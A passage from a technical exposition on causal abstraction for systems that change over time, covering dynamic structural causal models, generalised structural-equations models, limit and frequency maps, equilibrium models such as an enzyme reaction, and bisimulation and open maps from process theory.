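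Keeping only the values at a few moments is much riskier. GFP responds to everything tetR did between two measurements, so if we know tetR only at those moments, lacI may again help to predict GFP. A measurement schedule can also hide a cause. If one process disturbs another and the second recovers fully by the next measurement, the sampled model contains no arrow between them. The ring has the same problem if we sample it only every third tick.

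### Corrections to the 2024 version

Boeken and Mooij (2024) presented an earlier form of this framework in *Dynamic Structural Causal Models*. They have since added footnotes to that paper marking the claims that were wrong or incomplete.

One of these claims was that if a model with adapted mechanisms has exactly one solution under every intervention, the solution must be adapted too. An invented counterexample has two time steps. At step 1, the equation for $X$ only requires $X$ to equal itself, so any value satisfies it. At step 2, somebody flips a coin, and the equation for $X$ has a solution only if the value at step 1 matches the coin. Neither equation refers to the future, but in the only solution, $X$ at step 1 equals the result of the coin flip at step 2. Requiring a unique solution up to every intermediate time, and not just over the whole period, is enough to rule this out.

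The 2024 paper also claimed that marginalising a model with unique solutions always gives another model with unique solutions. The proof relied on the mistaken claim about adapted solutions, and the result is false as stated.

The paper also assumed, without a valid proof, that the stochastic differential equations satisfy a strict uniqueness condition from the theory of models with loops. That condition allows exceptions of probability zero, but they must be the same for all inputs. The theorem that Boeken and Mooij used allows different exceptions for each of the infinitely many inputs. The do-calculus and the other graphical results therefore had no valid proof for these equations until the 2026 paper proved them under a weaker condition.

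The remaining large correction is about *local independence*, which roughly means that the past of one process doesn't help to predict the immediate tendency of another. The 2024 paper tested whether the past of $A$ helps to predict the value of $B$ at time $t$, given everything $B$ did before $t$. But if $B$ moves continuously, its values just before $t$ already fix its value at $t$, so the past of $A$ never helps and the test always finds local independence. The 2026 version instead uses the whole stretch of $B$'s trajectory after some moment. One of the 2024 theorems about local independence still partly holds under extra conditions, and a result about the time-split graph replaces the rest.

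### One variable for every instant

The other way to put trajectories into a causal model is to have a variable for each process at each instant. With finitely many variables and no loops, a structural causal model always has exactly one outcome, because we can start with the variables that depend on no others and work forward. Peters and Halpern (2021), in *Causal Modeling With Infinitely Many Variables*, show that this can fail when there are infinitely many variables. Suppose that each variable is 0 or 1 and

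$$X_1=X_2,\qquad X_2=X_3,\qquad X_3=X_4,\ \ldots$$

No variable depends on itself, even indirectly. But the equations have two solutions, one with every variable at 0 and one with every variable at 1, and there is no first variable whose value would determine which solution holds.

For example, let $X_i$ be 1 if a particular cup was Ana's $i$ ticks ago. If our only rule is that a cup belongs to whoever owned it one tick earlier, the cup may always have been Ana's or may never have been hers. The rule can carry an identity along a trajectory, but we have to specify that identity at some moment.

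In discrete time, we can solve the problem by starting at tick 0. This doesn't work in continuous time, because each instant depends on earlier ones and no instant comes immediately after 0. We could approximate continuous time with small steps, but we would need new equations for every system and would have to check that the answers didn't depend on the step size.

Peters and Halpern drop the equations instead. Their *generalised structural-equations model* consists of a signature and a function. The function takes the values of the outside variables and an allowed intervention, and returns the set of possible outcomes, which may contain one outcome, many or none. The only restriction is that every outcome must agree with the intervention, so a variable set to 3 must equal 3. These models are exactly as expressive as causal constraints models, which other researchers had designed for systems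 in equilibrium, but are defined more simply.

For a system of differential equations, the outcomes are all the trajectories that agree with the intervention and obey the equations wherever there is no intervention. If an intervention holds one variable constant for a while, the others must still obey their own equations during that time. Without this requirement, the model would be useless for such interventions. For example, if an intervention holds $X$ at 0 from time 0 to time 1 in the system $\dot X=Y$, $\dot Y=X$, suspending both equations would let $Y$ vary arbitrarily during that time.

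### Interventions on a circuit

Peters and Halpern apply the definition to a circuit with a voltage source, a capacitor and an inductor. The charge $Q$ on the capacitor and the current $K$ obey

$$\dot Q=K,\qquad \dot K=\frac{V}{L}-\frac{Q}{LC}.$$

With $V=C=L=2$ and no charge or current at the start, the solution is $Q(t)=4-4\cos(t/2)$. Suppose the capacitor breaks if its charge exceeds 6. Left alone, it breaks at about $t=4.2$. The operators could try several things:

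| Intervention | Range of the charge afterwards | Does the capacitor break? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 8 | Yes |
| Set the charge to 0 at time 4 | −1.4 to 9.4 | Yes |
| Hold the current at 0 between times 3 and 4 | 3.7 to 4.3 | No |
| Set the current to 0 at time 4 only | 2.3 to 5.7 | No |

Removing the charge at time 4 eventually makes things worse, because the current is still about 1.8 and the charge, now further from its balance point of 4, swings more widely than before. Stopping the current works because it removes the motion. An intervention at a single instant can therefore change the whole later trajectory, and the outcome depends on which quantity the operators set and when.

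The example also raises the question of what *caused* the capacitor to survive. Peters and Halpern use a definition that requires a cause to be minimal, so that no part of it would have been enough. Setting the current to 0 at time 4 counts as a cause under this definition, but holding it at 0 for the whole interval does not.

With infinitely many variables, there may be no minimal cause. Peters and Halpern describe a room that cools from 20 degrees to 18 while its heater is off. If the heater had been on during any short interval, the room would have ended up warmer. But every interval contains a shorter one for which the same is true, so no interval is minimal. We can instead call the heater being off at a single instant a cause, because turning it on at that instant could have left it on for a while. This requires a model that allows interventions at single instants. Finding a definition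 of cause that works for infinitely many variables in general is an open problem.

### The shell game

Generalised models can also describe some situations with finitely many variables that ordinary structural equations can't. In one example from Peters and Halpern, Suzy plays a game with two shells, and shell 1 hides a dollar. If she turns over a shell, the house turns over the other one. She wins the dollar if she picked shell 1 and nothing if she picked shell 2.

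The model has one variable for each shell, which is 1 if the shell has been turned over, and a variable $Z$ for Suzy's winnings. The allowed interventions are turning over shell 1 and turning over shell 2. Either intervention leaves both shells turned over, but $Z$ is 1 after the first and 0 after the second. A structural equation for $Z$ would have to compute her winnings from the state of the shells, so it would give the same value both times. A generalised model can give different values because its outcomes can depend on the intervention as well as the resulting state.

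This only works because the list of allowed interventions leaves out "turn over both shells". If we added it, the usual rules of causal reasoning would lead to a contradiction. Turning over shell 1 already causes shell 2 to be turned over, so also turning over shell 2 ourselves should change nothing, and Suzy should win the dollar. By the same argument starting from shell 2, she should win nothing.

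We could fix the structural equation by adding a variable for Suzy's choice, but Peters and Halpern consider this redundant because the intervention already describes what she chose. We could instead let each shell's value be its trajectory. Two different histories end in the same state, as with Ana's cup, but their trajectories differ. The house moves only after Suzy does, so we can see from the trajectories which shell was turned over first and compute her winnings from that.

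### What the generalised models lose

Each variable in an ordinary structural causal model has its own equation, so we can draw a graph of the model and use the do-calculus on it. A generalised model needs no separate equations, so it may have no such graph, and the do-calculus doesn't apply. Peters and Halpern accept this limitation because a single definition then covers many kinds of system, from thermostats to the rule-based models that biologists use for chemical reactions. They can still ask what caused an event, since their definition of a cause refers only to interventions and outcomes.

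The loss is considerable for Ana's cup, because a generalised model could correctly list where the cup ends up after each intervention without explaining how its position at one time leads to its position at the next. Knowing the results of some interventions might then not help us predict the results of others. The mechanisms in a time-split model do explain how each position leads to the next, as long as the modeller can write them down for a fixed list of processes.

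Some general reasoning is still possible without a graph. Halpern and Peters (2022), in *Reasoning About Causal Models With Infinitely Many Variables*, give a complete set of axioms for generalised models. Their language includes statements such as "after we set $X$ to 1, $Y$ is 0", but only for allowed interventions. If each intervention has finitely many possible outcomes, two models that agree on every such statement have the same outcomes. This can fail when an intervention has infinitely many outcomes, as can happen in systems that change over time. To check that a coarse model matches a fine one, we may therefore have to compare their sets of trajectories directly, rather than only the causal statements that are true in each.

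## When does a map from fine trajectories to coarse ones respect interventions?

Exact transformation doesn't require a model's states to be momentary, so we can let $\mathcal X$ be a set of fine trajectories and $\mathcal Y$ a set of coarse trajectories. A fine intervention $i$ forces one or more fine processes along chosen trajectories, for the whole run or part of it. The value map $\tau$ turns each fine trajectory into a coarse one, and the intervention map $\omega$ turns each forced fine trajectory into a forced coarse one. The coarse model abstracts the fine one if $\omega$ is onto and preserves the order of interventions, and the same consistency equation holds as before.

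That equation now compares distributions over whole coarse trajectories, so a coarse model could give the right probability for every position at every tick and still fail if it gave the wrong probability for two positions occurring in the same run.

We can also require $\tau$ to be adapted, meaning that the coarse state at any time is determined by the fine trajectory up to that time. Without this requirement, the present coarse state may depend on the fine future.

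The order condition also applies to extending an intervention in time. Forcing a process along a trajectory until noon is lower in the order than forcing it along the same trajectory until midnight. So extending the intervention may add to its translation, but can't contradict the translation of the shorter intervention.

The consistency equation comes from Rubenstein and colleagues, forced trajectories from the 2016 work on dynamic structural causal models, and adaptedness from Boeken and Mooij, who apply it to mechanisms inside one model rather than to maps between two. None of these works combines the three into a definition of abstraction between models that both run through time, so few theorems have been proved about the combined definition. One theorem that carries over is that exact transformations compose, so if a second model abstracts the first and a third abstracts the second,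 the third abstracts the first. Adapted maps also compose, so we can build a coarse model in stages.

Many useful maps are undefined on some trajectories. Lorenz and Tull restate exact transformation with an intervention map that may leave some fine interventions untranslated, and *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) lets the value map be partial as well. For trajectories, $\tau$ should then be defined with probability one under every intervention that $\omega$ translates. A modeller can easily abuse this freedom by leaving out the interventions on which a poor map fails, so that the map passes.

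The definition can also allow some error. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) describes an approximate transformation, which allows a mismatch of size $\eta$, given a distribution over fine interventions and a distance between coarse outcomes. Setting $\eta=0$ gives the exact version. For trajectories, the size of the mismatch depends heavily on which distance we choose. If a coarse model has an object arrive one tick late at every site, we could count that as one small delay or as an error at every tick.

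### Which interventions on the ring have a translation?

On the same ring of six sites, a fair coin decides at each tick whether both tokens rest or both move one site clockwise. Token A starts at site 0, and $\tau$ uses the record of occupied sites to track it.

If we force the occupied sites to be {1, 4} at tick 1, A is at site 1 and then rests or advances by coin flip. The coarse model predicts the same if we set A's position to 1 at tick 1. Forcing the whole sequence {0, 3}, {1, 4}, {2, 5}, {0, 3} amounts to moving A through sites 0, 1, 2 and 3. Both interventions satisfy consistency.

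Now suppose we force the sites to be {0, 3} at tick 3 but let coin flips determine the earlier ticks. In a quarter of runs, the tokens rested twice, so A is at site 0. In another quarter, they moved twice, so the forced state completes a third step and A is at site 3. In the other half, the tokens were at {1, 4}, and no permitted move leads from there to {0, 3}, so $\tau$ has no value. A coarse intervention on A's position at tick 3 would have to give it a single value, so this fine intervention has no translation, although forcing the entire history up to the same state does have one.

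Deleting the token at site 0 has no translation either, because it removes A in some runs and B in others, while $\omega$ takes only the intervention as input. The coarse model could include the rule "remove whichever token is at site 0" as a separate intervention, but under the usual definition every intervention sets variables to fixed values.

### Keeping only the limit

Rubenstein and colleagues' theorem about limits is the clearest published case of a value map on trajectories. The fine model is

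$$X_{t+1}=AX_t+E,$$

where $X_t$ lists several quantities, $A$ is a table of coefficients, and the noise $E$ varies between runs but stays constant within each run. The theorem requires $A$ to be a contraction, meaning that each step brings any two states closer together by at least some fixed proportion. The map $\tau$ sends each trajectory to its limit $Y$, and the coarse equations are

$$Y^i=\frac{\sum_{j\ne i}A_{ij}Y^j+E^i}{1-A_{ii}}.$$

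For example, let $X_1$ become $0.5X_1+1$ at each tick and let $X_2$ become $0.2X_1+0.5X_2+1$. The coarse equations are $Y_1=2$ and $Y_2=0.4Y_1+2$, so the limits are 2 and 2.8. If we hold $X_1$ at 5 forever, the coarse model gives $Y_2=0.4\times5+2=4$, and $X_2$ in the fine model also converges to 4.

| Fine intervention | $X_1$ in the long run | $X_2$ in the long run | Value of the limit map |
|---|---|---|---|
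| None | 2 | 2.8 | (2, 2.8) |
| Hold $X_1$ at 5 forever | 5 | 4 | (5, 4) |
| Hold $X_1$ at 5 for 1,000 ticks | 2 | 2.8 | (2, 2.8) |
| Hold $X_1$ at 5 at even ticks only | alternates between 5 and 3.5 | alternates between 3.6 and 3.8 | none |

The theorem covers only the first two rows, because its allowed interventions hold quantities constant for all time. We could add the third row without breaking consistency, but $\omega$ would have to map a thousand ticks of intervention to "do nothing". We can't add the last row, because its trajectory has no limit.

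The theorem explains how a causal model can contain a loop. If $X_1$ also depended on $X_2$, each quantity would affect the other after one tick, so the fine model would contain no loop, but the two limits would depend on each other. The theorem's statement has a small gap, because time runs over all the integers and the equations therefore have many solutions. For example, $X_1(t)=2+c\times0.5^t$ is a solution for any number $c$. These solutions all have the same limit, and starting the process at tick 0 with given values makes the solution unique.

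The limit map isn't adapted. Two trajectories can agree for a million ticks and then approach different limits, so no finite history determines the coarse value. We may be able to predict the limit if we know the equations, but that relies on the fine model, not on the map.

A long-run average does better on the last row of the table, where $X_1$ averages 4.25 and $X_2$ averages 3.7. The coarse equation gives the same value for $X_2$, $0.4\times4.25+2=3.7$, because the equations are linear and $X_1$'s noise is the same in every run. If the noise varied between runs, $X_1$ would vary at odd ticks and its average would vary too, so the intervention would no longer set the coarse variable to one value.

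### Averages over time and interventions on frequencies

Noise that stays constant through a run is unusual. Janzing, Rubenstein and Schölkopf (2018), in *Structural causal models for macro-variables in time-series*, studied a pair of processes that receive fresh, independent noise at every tick:

$$X_{t+1}=\alpha X_t+E^X_t,\qquad Y_{t+1}=\beta X_t+\gamma Y_t+E^Y_t.$$

Neither process converges, but the joint distribution of $X$ and $Y$ at a single moment does. Can a static model with one arrow from $X$ to $Y$ reproduce both this distribution and the effect of holding $X$ constant?

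Let $\alpha=\gamma=0.5$ and $\beta=1$. In observations, when $X$ is one unit higher, $Y$ is on average $\alpha\beta/(1-\alpha\gamma)\approx0.67$ units higher. But holding $X$ one unit higher for all time raises $Y$ by $\beta/(1-\gamma)=2$. In a static model with one arrow and no hidden common cause, these two numbers would have to be equal, so no such model fits both. The mismatch is larger if $\alpha$ is 0, because $X$ and $Y$ are independent at any given moment, but the same intervention still raises $Y$ by 2.

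The numbers differ because an observer sees $X$ at one moment, whereas the intervention changes all its past values too. With these coefficients,

$$Y_t=X_{t-1}+\tfrac12X_{t-2}+\tfrac14X_{t-3}+\ldots+\text{noise}.$$

The right cause of $Y_t$ is a weighted sum $X_f$ of past values of $X$. The equation $Y_t=X_f+\text{noise}$ holds whether we observe $X$ or force it along any bounded trajectory, and all forced trajectories with the same $X_f$ have the same effect on $Y_t$. Holding $X$ at $x$ makes $X_f$ equal to $2x$, which gives the correct effect. Janzing and colleagues prove that any weighted sum of $Y$'s values has a matching weighted sum of $X$'s values, and that the pair is an exact transformation of the two processes.

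This $X_f$ is adapted, because it uses only the past. But its weights depend on how quickly the influence of the past on $Y$ decays, so they reflect the effect as well as the cause. If $X$ also influenced a third process with a different $\gamma$, we would need a different summary of $X$ for that process's value at a given moment, so no single coarse variable for $X$ would serve for both processes.

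Janzing and colleagues found a way to use nearly the same weights for both processes. They take the weights from a wave with frequency $\nu$ over a long window of time. Shifting a wave by one tick only multiplies it by the complex number $z=e^{2\pi i\nu}$ (apart from the ends of the window), so the matching weights for $X$ are almost a multiple of those for $Y$. This gives

$$Y_\nu\approx\frac{\beta z}{1-\gamma z}\,X_\nu+\text{noise},$$

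where $X_\nu$ and $Y_\nu$ are the components of the two processes at that frequency. The error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the window's length.

An intervention on one frequency of $X$ therefore affects only the same frequency of $Y$. With the numbers above, a very slow wave in $X$ produces a wave in $Y$ twice as large. The factor is about 0.89 for a wave that repeats every four ticks and 0.67 for one that alternates at every tick. This separation depends on the equations being linear and staying the same over time. If $Y_{t+1}$ were $X_t^2$, a wave in $X$ would produce a wave in $Y$ at double the frequency.

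A frequency component depends on the whole window, so it isn't adapted, unlike a running sum of past values. It suits questions about lasting patterns, such as the effect of a seasonal cycle, better than questions about the current state.

### One coarse intervention, several fine ones

Recording a process only at certain times can make interventions ambiguous. Suppose that each day Dana writes down a random number, Eli copies Dana's number from the day before, and Faye copies Eli's number from the day before. An observer who looks only every second day will see Faye copying Dana's numbers two days late, while Eli's numbers will look unrelated to the others'.

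Now somebody makes Eli write 7 on every day the observer looks. If Eli writes 7 only on those days, the observer sees no change in Faye's numbers, because Faye's entries on those days copy what Eli wrote on the days between. If Eli writes 7 every day, all of Faye's numbers become 7. The observer records the same numbers for Eli in both cases, so "set Eli's number to 7" has no single effect in the sampled model.

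As we saw, sampling can hide a cause from an observer. In this example, even someone who could experiment on Eli would get contradictory results, depending on what happened between observations.

Adding up values over time causes a similar problem. Suppose the observer groups the days in pairs and records each person's total for the pair. Raising Dana's number by 1 on the first day of a pair raises Eli's total for that pair, but raising it on the second day raises Eli's total for the next pair. Dana's total changes by the same amount either way, yet the effect on Eli seems immediate in one case and delayed in the other. We can avoid this ambiguity by allowing only interventions that add the same amount on both days, the same kind of restriction that made the limit map exact.

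Averages over several variables can conceal even the direction of causation. In an example from Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022), in *Phenomenological Causality*, $X_1$ determines $Y_1$, and $Y_2$ determines $X_2$:

$$Y_1=X_1,\qquad X_2=Y_2.$$

The coarse variables are the averages $\bar X=(X_1+X_2)/2$ and $\bar Y=(Y_1+Y_2)/2$. If we raise $\bar X$ by 1 by adding 2 to $X_1$, then $\bar Y$ also rises by 1. If we add 2 to $X_2$ instead, $\bar Y$ doesn't change. We can also raise $\bar X$ by 1 and change $\bar Y$ by any amount if we adjust $X_1$ and $X_2$ together. Someone who can act only on $X_1$ and $Y_1$ will conclude that $\bar X$ causes $\bar Y$, while someone who can act only on $X_2$ and $Y_2$ will conclude that $\bar Y$ causes $\bar X$.

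Janzing and Garrido Mejia therefore propose to define causal direction relative to a set of elementary actions. The definition on trajectories similarly starts from a list of allowed interventions. They also give examples that unfold over time. In one, a household uses less electricity this hour by not starting the dishwasher. Its later consumption depends on whether someone washes the dishes by hand or runs the machine later. The history of electricity use up to this hour is the same either way, so a map on those histories can't separate the two interventions. To separate them, the fine model would have to include the dirty dishes.

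In *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, Xia and Bareinboim (2025) introduce projected abstractions, which keep an ambiguous coarse variable and attach probabilities to its possible meanings. These address failures of the *abstract invariance condition*, which says that two fine values may share a coarse value only if they have the same effects on the other coarse variables. The condition is hard to verify, and they expect it to fail when someone compresses data without checking whether the lost details matter. Projected abstractions move those details into the coarse model's noise, so setting a coarse variable corresponds to choosing at random among the fine values it could stand for.

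In their example, two companies sell three insurance plans. Plans 1 and 2 are cheap, and plan 3 is expensive. Claims succeed 90% of the time under plans 1 and 3 but only 10% of the time under plan 2. The coarse model records only whether a plan is cheap or expensive. Among customers with cheap plans, 80% have plan 1 at the first company and 20% at the second. If we keep these proportions when we give everyone a cheap plan, claims succeed 74% of the time at the first company and 26% at the second.

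These answers are reasonable for an analyst who wants an average, but no individual customer has a plan with a 74% success rate. The same method applied to the ring might translate "delete the token at site 0" as removing A with probability one half. That could be correct across many runs, but each individual run removes either A or B, and which one can be read from the history.

### Causal graphs that leave time out

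Many causal models don't specify times. In *The Case for Time in Causal DAGs*, Reisach, Weichwald and colleagues (2025) examine a graph with a single arrow from aspirin to headache. (A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a set of arrows that never lead back to where they started.) The arrow means that taking aspirin can change a later headache. The absence of an arrow from headache to aspirin is ambiguous. It could mean that headaches never lead people to take aspirin, which is false. Or the graph might describe only aspirin taken before the headache, in which case it doesn't cover aspirin taken afterward.

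The direction of causation between aspirin and headache depends on the times considered. Taking aspirin at 9:00 affects the person's headache at 10:00, which affects whether they take aspirin at 11:00. The graph of the first two events has an arrow from aspirin to headache, and the graph of the last two has an arrow from headache to aspirin. If "aspirin" means the total taken at 9:00 and 11:00, each variable affects the other and the graph contains a cycle. Assuming that causes come before their effects, Reisach and colleagues conclude that two variables can form a cycle only if at least one of them refers to more than one time.

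They propose *composite variables* to make this explicit. To define one, a modeller lists the possible measurement times, says how to pick a fixed number of them in each run (perhaps at random), and chooses a function that combines the measured values into one number. For instance, a patient's smoking could be defined as the number of cigarettes smoked between two dates divided by the time between them. The function must give a different result whenever exactly one of the measured values changes.

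A composite variable is a value map on a trajectory, and the last requirement ensures that any intervention that changes the trajectory at a single measured time also changes the composite variable. The limit map violates this requirement at every time, since changing any finite number of values doesn't change the limit. But meeting the requirement doesn't guarantee consistency. The total number of cigarettes a person has smoked meets it, yet two people can reach the same total by smoking heavily in different decades, with different effects on their health now.

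### Equilibria that depend on the start

A model of equilibria can mispredict interventions even if every equation in it is correct. Suppose water runs into a bath at 6 litres a minute and drains at 0.2 litres a minute for each centimetre of depth. At equilibrium the outflow equals the inflow, so the outflow is 6 litres a minute and the depth is 30 cm. We could write this as a causal model in which the inflow determines the outflow and the outflow determines the depth. Now suppose somebody holds the depth at 15 cm by bailing out water. The model predicts that the outflow through the drain stays at 6 litres a minute, because depth has no effect on outflow in the model, but it actually falls to 3.

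The other way of assigning the equations, in which the inflow determines the depth and the depth determines the outflow, gives the right answer. We can't choose between the two assignments from the equilibrium values alone. We also need to know the dynamics, in particular that the inflow and outflow change the depth and that the depth drives the outflow. Iwasaki and Simon (1994) and Dash (2005) were among those who identified difficulties of this general kind. Dash studied whether intervening and then waiting for equilibrium gives the same result as waiting for equilibrium and then intervening.

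For some systems, no assignment works. Blom, Bongers and Mooij (2018), in *Beyond Structural Causal Models*, prove this for a common chemical reaction. An enzyme $E$ binds to a substrate $S$ to form a complex $C$, which either falls apart again or releases a product $P$ and frees the enzyme. Substrate flows in at a constant rate, and product flows out. The total amount of enzyme, free and bound, never changes:

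$$C(t)+E(t)=C(0)+E(0).$$

Where the system settles depends on this total. With the rates that Blom and colleagues use in their simulations, the equilibrium concentrations are:

| Intervention | Concentration | Total enzyme 1 | Total enzyme 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $S$ | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| None | $C$ | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Hold $S$ at 0.6 | $C$ | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Hold $E$ at 0.5 | $S$ | 1.02 | 1.02 |

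Without an intervention, the total affects $S$ but not $C$. Holding $S$ constant makes $C$ depend on the total, while holding $E$ constant stops $S$ from depending on the total.

No structural causal model with the variables $S$, $E$, $C$ and $P$ can reproduce all this. If we hold every variable except $S$, the reaction rates determine where $S$ settles, and the structural equation for $S$ has to give that value. The same argument determines the equations for $E$, $C$ and $P$. None of these equations depends on the starting amounts, because with three variables held, the fourth settles at the same value wherever it started. But without an intervention, the four equations together have a family of solutions, one for each total, and the model contains nothing that could select the right one.

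Blom and colleagues replace structural equations with *causal constraints*. Each constraint is a relation between variables together with the interventions under which it still holds. The balance equation for $S$ holds unless someone intervenes on $S$, and the conservation of enzyme holds unless someone intervenes on $C$ or $E$. If $C is held fixed, $S-E$ changes at a constant rate forever, so the system has no equilibrium unless $C$ is held at exactly the value where that rate is zero. The constraints then have a solution exactly when the system has an equilibrium. A causal constraints model can also express laws that no intervention breaks, such as the ideal gas law, but like the generalised models of Peters and Halpern, it has no ready-made causal graph.

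In this example, the limit map gives the right coarse value whenever the reaction settles. The problem is requiring the coarse model to have one equation per variable. A proof that no *structural* coarse model exists therefore doesn't rule out a coarse model of another form.

One cup is Ana's from the start, and ordinary moves don't change which one it is, just as the reaction doesn't change the total amount of enzyme. But anyone can find that total at any time by adding $C$ and $E$, whereas knowing which places on the table are occupied isn't enough to tell which cup is Ana's.

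### Are static causal models summaries of equilibria?

The doctoral thesis *Towards Realistic Models of Change* proposes a general account of why models without time work as well as they do. On this view, a static causal model compresses a dynamical one by discarding the timing and keeping the equilibrium and how each lasting intervention shifts it. *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2026) describes a similar approach, Ryan and Dablander's equilibrium causal models, which summarise dynamical systems for use with data collected at a single point in time.

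The main result concerns linear processes with fresh noise at every tick, where each variable depends on the last $p$ ticks. The static model adds up the coefficients for all those ticks:

$$\tilde X=(A_1+\ldots+A_p)\tilde X+\tilde u.$$

For Janzing and colleagues' pair of processes, it gives $\tilde Y=\tilde X+0.5\tilde Y+\tilde u_Y$, so holding $\tilde X$ one unit higher raises $\tilde Y$ by 2, as it should. To make observations agree with this too, the proposal compares the static model with a scaled sum over time,

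$$Z_t=\mu+\frac{1}{\sqrt t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}(X_i-\mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the process. This is close to the frequency method with the frequency set to zero. The interventions are either a constant push, such as a permanent tax increase, or a constant pull towards a target value.

The proposal deals with the mismatch between observing and intervening, but it deals less well with the enzyme, whose equilibrium depends on where it starts. Its convergence conditions exclude such systems because they guarantee the same final distribution from every starting point.

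Stability under interventions is a further problem. The thesis gives an example based on a pendulum balanced upright on a cart:

$$X^1_t=-0.71\,X^2_{t-1}+\varepsilon^1_t,\qquad X^2_t=0.71\,X^1_{t-1}+1.41\,X^2_{t-1}+\varepsilon^2_t.$$

$X^1$ represents the position of the cart and $X^2$ the angle of the pendulum. Without intervention, the cart's movements keep the pendulum up and the system is stable. If we hold the cart still, any deviation of the pendulum from its balance point grows by a factor of 1.41 at each tick, and the pendulum falls. Pulling the cart towards a fixed position has the same result if the strength of the pull exceeds about 0.21. The static equations don't show this instability. With the cart held at 1, they still have a definite solution, in which the pendulum's value is about −1.71, but the noisy system will never stay near that balance point. To know which interventions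 we can use the static model for, we have to check stability in the dynamics each time. However, a stable process with no loops between different variables stays stable under all these pulls.

The thesis also acknowledges that the static summary doesn't cover processes with long-term trends, policies that last three years or change with results, or non-linear systems with feedback. It describes other cases where an equilibrium exists but leaves out what we want to know. In an idealised model, if a government fixed the number of births per year, the population would have equal numbers at every age after about 110 years, but pension planners need to know about the decades in between. In a model of predators and prey, the interesting behaviour is the repeated rise and fall of the two populations, not the point at which both would remain constant.

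The scaled sum also doesn't quite fit the definition of exact transformation, which uses the same $\tau$ for every intervention. The average $\mu$ has to be the average under the current intervention. If we kept the old average after raising the mean of $Y$ by 2, the scaled sum would grow like $2\sqrt t$ and never settle. We could keep $\tau$ fixed by taking $\mu$ to be the trajectory's own long-run average, but then $\tau$ would depend on the trajectory's infinite future.

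The coarse variable doesn't describe $Y$ at a single moment, either. With $X$ held constant in Janzing and colleagues' example, $Y_t$ has a variance of 1.33, while the static model gives $\tilde Y$ a variance of 4. The means agree, so the static model can be used to predict average long-term effects, but not the probability that $Y$ exceeds some threshold tomorrow.

Finally, only the distribution of the scaled sum across many runs converges. Along any one run the sum never settles, so a single trajectory has no coarse value. This may not matter to an economist who wants the average effect of a tax, but we can't use such a summary to work out where Ana's cup is now, because that depends on one particular run.

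## Is it enough to match trajectories one at a time?

It would be convenient if we could check a coarse model by pairing its trajectories with those of the fine model and confirming that neither has any left over. The theory of processes in computer science has a standard example of why this fails. Noll and Thiemann (2025), in *Lecture 4*, of a course on concurrency, compare two drinks machines. At one, which we can call the menu machine, the customer pays and then chooses coffee or tea. At the other, the lottery machine, inserting the coin settles which drink is available. In symbols,

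$$M=\text{coin}.(\text{coffee}.M+\text{tea}.M),\qquad L=\text{coin}.\text{coffee}.L+\text{coin}.\text{tea}.L,$$

where a dot means "and then" and a plus sign means "or".

A *trace* is a sequence of actions that a process can perform from its starting state, and two processes are *trace equivalent* if they have the same set of traces. The two machines are trace equivalent because each can perform coin then coffee, or coin then tea, any number of times in any order. But pressing "tea" after paying always works at the menu machine, while at the lottery machine it fails whenever inserting the coin has selected coffee.

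Adding probabilities doesn't help, because if the lottery is fair and the menu machine's customers choose at random, the two machines give the same distribution over trajectories. The consistency equation would distinguish them only if "press tea after paying" is among the allowed interventions.

### Simulation and bisimulation

Process theorists compare machines by the moves available in each state. One process *simulates* another if it can match every move the other makes, and can keep matching from the states they reach. The menu machine simulates the lottery machine, but the lottery machine doesn't simulate the menu machine, because after the coin it offers only one drink, while the menu machine can still produce either.

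A *bisimulation* is a relation between the states of two processes in which related states can match each other's moves. If states $p$ and $q$ are related and $p$ can move to $p'$ by some action, then $q$ can move by the same action to some $q'$ related to $p'$, and the same holds with $p$ and $q$ exchanged. Two processes are *bisimilar* if some bisimulation relates their starting states.

Bisimilarity requires more than a simulation in each direction. Suppose a faulty menu machine sometimes jams after taking the coin. It can match everything a working machine does, and the working machine can match everything it does, since a jammed machine makes no moves to match. But the two aren't bisimilar, because after the faulty machine jams, the working one can serve tea and the faulty one can't.

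Van Glabbeek (1990), in *The Linear Time*, arranges eleven equivalences from the coarsest, trace equivalence, to the finest, bisimilarity. He explains them through imaginary experiments with buttons and switches. In one experiment, the observer uses switches to block or allow each action, and sees when the machine gets stuck. If the observer allows only tea after the coin, the lottery machine sometimes gets stuck and the menu machine never does.

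This test also has limits. Suppose two machines choose the drink themselves and whirr before serving it, but one makes the choice when the coin goes in and the other makes it when the whirring starts. We can't tell them apart just by blocking and freeing actions. We would have to save a machine's state just after the coin goes in and run it forward from there several times.

| Pair of machines | Same traces? | Stuck in the same situations? | Does each simulate the other? | Bisimilar? |
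|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menu and lottery | Yes | No | No | No |
| Working and faulty menu | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Choosing at the coin and at the whirr | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Traces are enough for one large class of systems, the deterministic processes. A process is *deterministic* in this theory if an action never leads from one state to two different states. Noll and Thiemann prove Park's 1981 result that deterministic processes are bisimilar exactly when they have the same traces. The lottery machine isn't deterministic, because inserting a coin can lead to either of two states.

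### Open maps

A causal abstraction uses a map, while a bisimulation is a relation. Joyal, Nielsen and Winskel (1994), in *Bisimulation from Open Maps*, connect the two. Let $f$ be a map from a source system to a target system that sends each step to a step with the same label. To test whether $f$ is *open*:

1. Take any history $p$ of the source.
2. Find its image $f(p)$ in the target.
3. Extend the image to a longer history $q$, in any way the target allows.
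4. Look for an extension $p'$ of $p$ in the source whose image is $q$.

The map is open if the last step always succeeds. Writing $p\preceq p'$ when $p'$ extends $p$, the condition is

$$f(p)\preceq q\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\text{some } p'\succeq p \text{ has } f(p')=q.$$

One map from the lottery machine to the menu machine sends both of the lottery machine's paid states to the menu machine's single paid state. It sends every history of the lottery machine to a history of the menu machine. But suppose the lottery machine has taken the coin and can now serve only coffee. That history maps to "coin", which the menu machine can extend with tea. The lottery machine has no matching extension, so the map isn't open.

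For ordinary transition systems, Joyal and colleagues prove that checking single-step extensions is enough. They also prove that two systems are bisimilar exactly when some third system has an open map to each of them.

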